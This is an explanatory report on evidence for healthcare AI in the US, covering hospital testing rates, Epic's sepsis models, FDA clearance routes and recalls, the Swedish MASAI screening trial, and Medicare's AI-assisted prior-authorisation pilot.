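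News reports in early 2025 gave much lower figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. They came from a study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, that used the 2023 survey. These figures correspond to hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so comparing them with the 82% and 74% for 2024, which use a looser definition, exaggerates how quickly testing spread. On the stricter definition, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found 62.6% and 45% in the same survey, and Chang and colleagues found 63% and 44%. The small differences probably reflect which incomplete answers each team left out.

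| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that test anything hardly moved. The improvement came mainly from hospitals that extended their tests to more of their models.

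Even the stricter figures may overstate how much hospitals know. They don't show how thorough a test was, or whether a hospital ever dropped a model that did badly. A hospital could also answer yes if another hospital in the same group had done the test, although a model that works at one hospital may fail at another. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it tested for bias, even though the survey went to the person who should know best.

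### Stakes, money and skill

Nong's team also found that hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is the pattern we would expect if hospitals tested more carefully where mistakes do more harm, and it is the best evidence in the surveys that they do.

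This finding is weaker than it sounds, because hospitals reported what proportion of their models they had tested, not which ones. The two groups of hospitals also overlap heavily. In 2023, 92% of hospitals using models predicted inpatient risk and 36% automated billing, so at least three quarters of those with billing models also had inpatient models. The finding therefore compares hospitals with different mixes of software rather than different tasks within one hospital.

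The researchers suspect that hospitals underestimate the harm from administrative software. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, gives an example that supports them. A scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco, used details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss their appointments, then double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician, and this disproportionately affected patients the tool had marked as unreliable. Clinicians noticed the danger, and the hospital offered flexible appointments, video consultations and help with transport instead. A missed tumour is still far worse than a short appointment, but a hospital that assumes scheduling errors are harmless will not look for such problems.

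The study's other main finding was that hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger groups or built their own models. Severity cannot explain this, because a missed infection is as dangerous in a poor rural hospital as in a rich university hospital. Staff who can build a model can also test one, but a hospital that buys its software may have nobody with the skills. Nong's team lists cost, lack of technical capacity, underestimated harm, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing as possible reasons for not doing it.

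Size alone can produce such a gap, even when each patient faces the same danger. In the earlier example of a system with an uncertain error rate, a test was worth $5 million over 10,000 cases if each error cost $50,000. In a hospital with 500 cases a year, the same test is worth $250,000. If the test costs $100,000, both this hospital and one with 10,000 cases should run it. But if each hospital bears only 5% of the harm, the test is worth $250,000 to the large hospital and $12,500 to the small one, so only the large hospital has a financial reason to run it.

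### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of hospitals relying on a vendor's figures concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality. False alarms can also lead to needless antibiotics and tests, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore them.

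In 2018, Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in about 42% of US acute-care hospitals, released a regression model to predict sepsis. This is the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor use as a warning. Epic trained such models on data from a few hospitals and offered them to its customers across the country. Every 15 minutes, the sepsis model used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen cut-off triggered an alert.

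Two design choices probably made Epic's sepsis model look better in Epic's tests than on the wards. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as recorded in hospitals' billing codes, which don't always show correctly whether or when a patient had it. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model's score could rise when an alert was of little use.

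Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 of their hospital's patients. They measured how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model achieved 0.63 on the Michigan patients.

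*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's results at the cut-off that the researchers tested. The model missed 67% of the roughly 2,500 patients who developed sepsis, or about 1,700 people. It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, close to 7,000 people, of whom only 12% had sepsis.

Later research suggests that the model seldom helped even with the third of cases it caught, because doctors would usually have caught them anyway. When researchers counted only the predictions made before doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the model's performance fell below a moderate level.

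A second study covered more than 800,000 hospital visits at nine hospitals in one network. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Its AUC ranged across the hospitals from 0.72 down to 0.54, which is barely better than chance. The model tended to be least useful at the hospitals with the sickest patients, where an error could do the most harm. A test at one hospital in the network would also have been a poor guide to how well the model worked at another.

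Epic disputed the Michigan findings. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*) that the model helped clinicians save lives. Epic said that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health after it used the model, and that Yale had found a 7% reduction. Both these results and the Michigan findings could be right, because an inaccurate alert can still remind staff to look for sepsis, and a hospital may improve its training and treatment when it installs the software. Deaths are the outcome that matters most to patients, but Epic did not say in its statement how either organisation had separated the effect of the model from other changes. The figures therefore can't show that the model was accurate or that a better one would not have saved more people.

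The same article summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, in which employees of several major hospital groups complained that the model missed cases and raised too many false alarms. Some hospitals reported benefits after adjusting it, which took at least a year. These hospitals did evaluate the model locally, but after they had committed to using it.

### Epic's payments to hospitals

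STAT also found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive models and making other technical upgrades. The payments came from the Honor Roll, a programme Epic launched in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that it did not charge for the sepsis model. Members had to install a model to predict sepsis early, but they could use another vendor's or build their own.

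That answers the charge that Epic paid hospitals specifically to use its own product, but not the concern about caution. A free model that already works with the hospital's records is the easiest way to meet the condition. The payment adds to what the hospital gains from adoption, the *s* in the expected-cost rule, without making the model more accurate or its errors less harmful. Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard's centre for health law and policy, objected that Epic boasted about adoption rates while paying for adoption. High uptake is poor evidence of quality if the vendor has subsidised it, though it usually reassures other buyers.

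Epic still awards grants to health systems for adopting its recommended practices and latest features. *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia $418,000. The article lists eight areas that the grants cover, including finance, patient experience and "staying current", but none is specifically about testing software on local patients. Hospitals that receive grants can still do such testing. For example, MetroHealth in Cleveland is in the programme's top tier, and its researchers helped to run the most thorough independent test of Epic's new sepsis model.

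### The rebuilt model

Epic released this second version in 2022. It replaces the regression with a large set of decision trees, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and can be trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. (Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study.) All four systems had trained the model on their own patients' records before switching it on.

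The new version was better everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were realistic. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors recognised the illness.

The model still produces many false alarms. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeated alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts considerably but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

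The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The model gave a usable warning in 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that no one needed an alert, but a hospital would be wrong to expect the software to monitor every patient.

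The four sites also needed very different cut-offs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14, while Emory in Georgia could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients. Neither hospital could have learned this from a single national accuracy figure, and Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test the model for itself.

By August 2025, six months before the study appeared, 731 hospitals were using the new version. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before deployment, so that researchers can compare its scores with patients' outcomes while staff see no alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions this way, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care. The researchers therefore had to study the new version when it was already influencing treatment, and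 they cannot say whether it reduced deaths.

Hospitals have also been slow to stop using the model. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan results, over 100 health care organisations still used the original version. Some may have healthier patients, for whom it works better. Others may lack the means to switch properly, since Epic recommends training the new version on data from at least 35,000 visits, which could take a small hospital years to collect. But hospitals could also have turned the old model off without replacing it, and there is no public record of how many considered doing so.

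### Does the vendor's figure hold up?

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, looked for every independent test of Epic's predictive tools published up to August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients, and calculated average AUCs for five tools.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
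| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures are higher in every row, but the gap varies widely. The tool for predicting deterioration, which can determine whether a patient goes to intensive care, performed almost exactly as advertised. The tools for missed appointments and sepsis did far worse than advertised. The size of the gap has no clear relation to the stakes, so a hospital can't assume that a vendor has been more careful about the figures for its most important products, or discount all the vendor's figures by a fixed amount.

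Results also varied widely between sites. Even for the deterioration tool, whose average matched Epic's figure, results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Unfavourable results may be less likely to reach a journal, in which case the true averages are even lower. Most of the studies come from university hospitals and large health systems, so they provide little information about the small hospitals that are least able to run their own tests.

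TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* includes Epic's response that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and adapt its software locally. The first point is fair, and the four-site study supports it for sepsis. The second puts the responsibility on hospitals, 29% of which did not report testing most of their models for accuracy in 2024. Hospitals have not always had much information about the models, either. Stanford researchers compared Epic's documentation with 15 sets of expert guidelines. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* reports that most of the models' documents met the dozen most common recommendations, but together they followed barely 40% of all 220.

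### AI that writes the notes

Software that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note has spread even faster than predictive AI. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals with Epic's records software had adopted such a tool by June 2025. The study counted a hospital as soon as its health system had begun to install one, so the share of doctors using it was probably smaller. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of all hospitals in the 2025 national survey had adopted one. That made note-taking the most common use of AI, slightly ahead of predicting inpatient risk, which hospitals had been doing in some form for decades.

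Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used some kind of generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Part of this rise comes from a change in the question. Hospitals' use of AI built into the patient records, which is all the 2024 figure covered, rose from 32% to 61%.

Doctors have a strong reason to want the software. Yang and Graetz cite an estimate that doctors spend nearly two hours on records for every hour with patients. After adjusting for other differences, they found that adoption was 62% among the hospitals with the lightest workloads and 73% among those with the heaviest. Adoption was also higher where profit margins were higher. These results suggest that hospitals' decisions were influenced by how much they expected to save and whether they could afford the software.

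Richwine and colleagues attribute the rapid spread partly to a belief that administrative uses are less dangerous. A doctor who reads the draft note straight after the appointment can correct it from memory, and most errors in a note do no harm, so hospitals could have adopted these tools quickly and still matched their care to the risk.

Hospitals adopted AI note-taking tools before anyone had established how often the notes contain harmful errors. Yang and Graetz report that most studies have measured doctors' time and workload over short periods. They call for research on the quality of the notes and patient safety. A missing allergy or a wrong dose is much harder to detect once the note is in the record. In 2025, 33% of hospitals also used AI to summarise records for handovers between nurses, and 34% used it to write discharge summaries. An error in an AI-drafted note can therefore enter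 an AI-written summary read by a nurse who did not hear the original conversation.

Hospitals that tested their older models most thoroughly were somewhat slower to adopt generative AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, compared hospitals that already used it in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and also monitored them, were 12 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than hospitals that did only one of the three. This looks like deliberate caution, although the delay was only about a year. Hospitals that did none of the three were also slower than those that did one, probably because they lacked the technical staff to install anything new.

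The records supplier again made a large difference. Almost half of Epic's customers were already using generative AI in 2024, compared with 16% of those of its competitor Oracle. Everson and colleagues conclude that a hospital's records supplier and resources may influence adoption more than its ability to check the AI it adopts.

Nurses often deal with the errors that remain. Wells and Park (2026) held focus groups with nurses and combined their experiences into one fictional night shift in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The nurse encounters at least eight kinds of AI. She checks AI-written summaries and orders for mistakes, answers alerts from a remote nurse whose name she never learns, and cannot find anyone with the authority to override the scheduling software. An older man throws a shoe at the screen when an AI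 "nurse" meant to help discharge patients fails to understand his accent.

Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools, without any guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Focus groups can't show how common this is, and a nurse may not know about tests that her hospital has carried out. In the national survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said in 2024 that several bodies or managers were accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee. But the nurses' accounts suggest that some hospitals have made people responsible for evaluating AI without deciding who answers for a particular mistake, and that correcting AI output takes up the time of staff who had no part in choosing the software.

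## Does regulatory approval of medical AI demand more proof where risk is higher?

Hospitals that cannot test AI themselves may assume that a regulator has already done so. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, which include much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. By demanding stronger evidence for more dangerous devices, the FDA could make testing proportionate to risk even where hospitals have no money or incentive to do their own. It considers a device's risk first, but the evidence it requires for most AI devices depends heavily on whether a similar product is already on sale.

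### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into class I for low risk, class II for moderate risk, and class III for devices that could cause serious injury or illness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the main routes to market, which depend on a device's class and on whether it resembles an older one.

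| Route | Which devices use it | What the company must show | Share of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those similar to a device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device | 96.2% |
| De Novo | New types with low or moderate risk | That the device itself is safe and effective | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Mostly class III | The same, under the strictest review | 1.3% |

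The shares come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization*, which counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026.

A company that uses the 510(k) route picks an older device, called the "predicate", and shows that the new device has the same purpose and either works in the same way or is just as safe and effective. The company usually does not have to test the new device on patients. For class II devices, the FDA can also set special controls, which may include particular tests.

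A successful De Novo application makes the route to market easier for later products of the same kind. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* gives the example of software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images. The FDA put the first such product in class II through De Novo, so competitors can now name it as their predicate and use 510(k).

### Risk or novelty?

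This system makes sense when the older device is well proven and the new one behaves like it. Repeating every test for a slightly better blood-pressure cuff would waste money. The system suits AI less well, because two programs with the same purpose may have been trained on data from different patients and may make different mistakes. Weak evidence can also pass from one product to the next. Lin and colleagues note that a predicate may have reached the market without rigorous clinical tests, and that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices without AI. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), a company may even use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

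There is some evidence that novelty affects how much companies report. Lin's team read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Safety assessments were missing for 72.8% of the devices that came through 510(k), compared with 45% of those that came through De Novo. Risk class cannot explain the gap, because all 691 devices are in class II in the FDA's records. Novelty could explain it, since the makers of De Novo devices had no predicate to rely on. But there were only 20 De Novo devices, and companies may have given the FDA test results that are not in the public summaries.

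Windecker and colleagues examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 and found six implants. All six had come through 510(k), which is not the FDA's strictest review, even though removing a faulty implant may require surgery. Their makers later recalled two of them, but six devices are too few to estimate a recall rate.

Across all 903 devices, 55.9% had a clinical performance study at the time of authorisation. For another 24.1%, the documents stated that there had been no such study, and for the rest they did not mention one. Of the 505 studies that companies reported, 193 used existing data, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and only 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not specify the design of the other 259.

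Clinical performance studies usually measure how accurate a device is, and companies rarely test whether patients do better because of it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for only 34 devices, three of which had trials that mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Trials were more common for heart and neurology devices (nearly 10% of each) than for radiology devices (0.3%), but none of the 22 anaesthesia devices had one, although errors in anaesthesia can kill within minutes.

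The true number of trials is probably higher. The researchers found them through links in the FDA's documents, so they would have missed many that began after a device was on sale. They also acknowledge that a lack of published trials does not prove that the FDA's oversight is weak, since the agency also receives reports of malfunctions and injuries. And some devices hardly need an outcome trial. A program that measures organ volume, for example, can work well even if no one has shown that it saves lives.

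### What recalls reveal

If the FDA let devices through with too little testing, some of the faults should lead to recalls later. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list against its recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, some more than once. The researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered, which gave 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them.

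Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Part of this concentration is inevitable, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall. But the first year was still the riskiest after the study allowed for this. It estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

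Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for the others. Windecker's team found a similar pattern in an overlapping set of devices, where companies had reported a clinical study for 30% of recalled devices and 57% of the rest.

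These associations do not show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. One possible explanation is hardware. In Windecker's data, companies had recalled 12% of the AI devices that included a physical machine but 2% of those that were purely software. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a weak battery and a probe handle that might crack, which no clinical test of the algorithm would have caught. If the makers of scanners are also less likely to report clinical studies, hardware would produce some of the association. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. But hardware is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 14 of the 182 events involved physical hazards.

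Recalls, like incident reports, depend on someone noticing the fault. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee's team suggests that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but larger companies may also have more customers to report problems and more staff to investigate them.

Lee and colleagues describe recalls as uncommon. About 94% of the devices had none, and many recalls concern faults that never hurt a patient. How long problems lasted may be more worrying. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that most companies skip clinical trials because the FDA doesn't require them. He suggested that the agency could revoke a clearance after five years if the company still had no clinical data or other proof that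 the device works in practice.

### Software that escapes review

Some clinical software needs no FDA review. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines.
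3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions and gives dozens of examples, including several close pairs.

| Outside FDA review | Under FDA review |
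|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's long-term risk of heart disease | Predicting the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Choosing a course of care for chronic back pain | Choosing one for back pain after an accident |
| Estimating the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Using near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital |
| Ranking chemotherapy drugs according to published studies | Counting white blood cells in images |

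Whether a product needs review depends more on whether a professional has the time and information to catch a mistake, which the first section called detectability, than on how severe the mistake would be. In the last pair, the wrong chemotherapy can be fatal, yet a program that ranks the drugs can avoid review if it shows the oncologist which studies it used. The FDA reasons that people rely too readily on automated suggestions, especially in an emergency. The law makes two exceptions based on severity. Software risky enough for class III always counts as a device, and the government can order reviews of other software reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

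In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance in favour of vendors. The previous version, from 2022, generally treated software as a device if it gave the doctor only one recommendation. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the new guidance also no longer strictly rules out risk scores. The FDA still considers urgency, so alarms for strokes or sepsis, such as Epic's, remain devices.

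Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley, a law firm, calls the new position on single recommendations a significant departure, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same. The change seems to weaken a safeguard, because a doctor who sees one recommendation instead of three ranked options can simply accept it without comparing alternatives. The vendor also makes the initial judgment that there is no suitable alternative.

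The FDA made the change to reduce the burden on companies, and there is no sign that new evidence of safety prompted it. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comments first. According to the National Law Review, the FDA had defended some of its old positions only a year earlier.

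### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening is the strongest counterexample to this pattern of thin evidence. A missed cancer can grow for years, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers at Lund University tested AI for this task in the randomised MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, within Sweden's national screening programme.

Two radiologists normally read each scan there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or AI-supported reading. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* says that the software scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection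 and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas. Its autonomy was limited, because it set the number of radiologists who read a scan but never cleared a woman by itself.

The researchers checked for harm before drawing conclusions about benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 using the standard method. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but detection had not declined, which was reassuring. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

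*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial, the difference in detection was clear and AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) present the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
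| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they include tumours that the readers missed. The target was to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. This result doesn't justify AusDoc's headline that AI cuts these cancers by 12%, because the difference, about 82 cases against 93, could easily be due to chance.

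None of these results measures deaths, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. In a German study of 463,094 women, which was not randomised, radiologists also found more cancers with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it.

MASAI shows that a high-stakes use of AI can get a rigorous test before a health system relies on it, but not that regulators require one. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies paid for the trial, although the software was a commercial product. Vendors have much less reason to run trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward start-ups for FDA clearance rather than for proof of benefit to patients, and that insurers may cover a cleared device even without such proof. A public health system has to treat the cancers its screening misses, so it bears more of the cost of an error than the vendor does.

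Such trials are also hard to copy. Even with about 53,000 women in each group, the comparison of interval cancers depended on fewer than 200 cases. Studying an equally serious error that is ten times rarer would require a much larger trial.

### Is approval too slow?

Requiring a trial on the scale of MASAI for every product would be expensive for companies and could harm patients by delaying useful tools. Almost five years passed between MASAI's first participant and its final report, long enough for a vendor to replace its software several times. If the results hold elsewhere, a programme that screens a million women without AI would miss about 1,400 cancers that it could have found at that screening with AI.

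Some companies consider even the much lighter 510(k) review too slow. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to waive this review for some programs that detect, diagnose or prioritise suspected disease. The exemption would have applied to companies that already had a clearance for the same type of product, provided they monitored their products and trained users. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that American patients are worse off because of a gap between the US and other countries, and that the 48 responses to its petition broadly supported this view.

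They disagreed about the remedy. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, wrote that the FDA's process filters out poor algorithms, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let in new products, not just updates. The FDA refused the petition in April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* also quotes the FDA as arguing that one clearance may not show that a company can competently develop the next device. The FDA suggested that companies instead get its agreement to future product changes in advance,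 so that they would not need a new application for each update.

The evidence of harmful delay is thin. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, so many products reach the market despite review. That total does not show how many useful products arrived late or never arrived, but the companies and trade groups that complain of delay have a financial interest in faster approval. The most specific case is in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. Innolitics argues that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. It adds that a study tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

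In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a system that would tie the evidence it requires much more directly to the severity of harm. The system, set out in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software did both without supervision. The required evidence would rise with the grade, from tests on past cases to running the software alongside normal care without using its outputs and, for some products, prospective trials. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading risk on these two scales, but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay useful tools and discourage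 investment.

The same paper raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after a product is on sale. This would be reasonable for errors that doctors can spot and reverse, but riskier where the first sign of a fault may be a patient's death. The many unresolved recalls also suggest that companies are often slow to fix problems once they find them. The proposals are still under discussion. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

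## What happens when insurers use AI to decide what care to pay for?

The FDA generally does not review software that helps insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment, even though a refusal, like a missed diagnosis, can leave a patient untreated.

### Who saves and who is harmed

Under prior authorisation, an insurer must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient gets it. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and the insurer approves or refuses it. The aim is to prevent needless care, which wastes money and can injure patients. But KFF, a health-policy research group, notes in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) that prior authorisation can also delay or block care that patients need.

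An insurer that wrongly approves a request pays for useless care, and the patient may have a pointless operation. But if it wrongly refuses, the patient goes without the treatment or pays for it, and the insurer keeps the money unless someone successfully challenges the refusal.

Few people appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose a Medicare Advantage plan, run by a private insurer that the government pays a largely fixed amount per person. KFF's analysis found that these insurers refused 3.2 million requests to pay for care in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed.

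Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses nursing care that would cost it $10,000. If patients appealed 12% of such refusals and won every time, the insurer would still save an average of $8,800 per wrong refusal. This sum leaves out the harm to the patient, such as a fall at home or a permanent limp. More severe harm gives the insurer a financial reason for caution only if it makes patients more likely to appeal, sue or leave.

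The sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) points out that older people often have less money to pay for refused care themselves, and that insurers' letters can require a college reading level. Rural doctors may have no staff to spare for appeals.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely used prior authorisation. This changed in January 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history. In the pilot, which is due to run until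 the end of 2031, private technology companies use AI to assess doctors' requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee and spine procedures, and skin substitutes for wounds.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out its reasons in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). It cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. It puts spending on services of little value in traditional Medicare much lower, at $1.9–5.8 billion in 2022, when Medicare as a whole cost roughly $1 trillion. But such services can hurt patients as well as taxpayers, particularly if they involve surgery.

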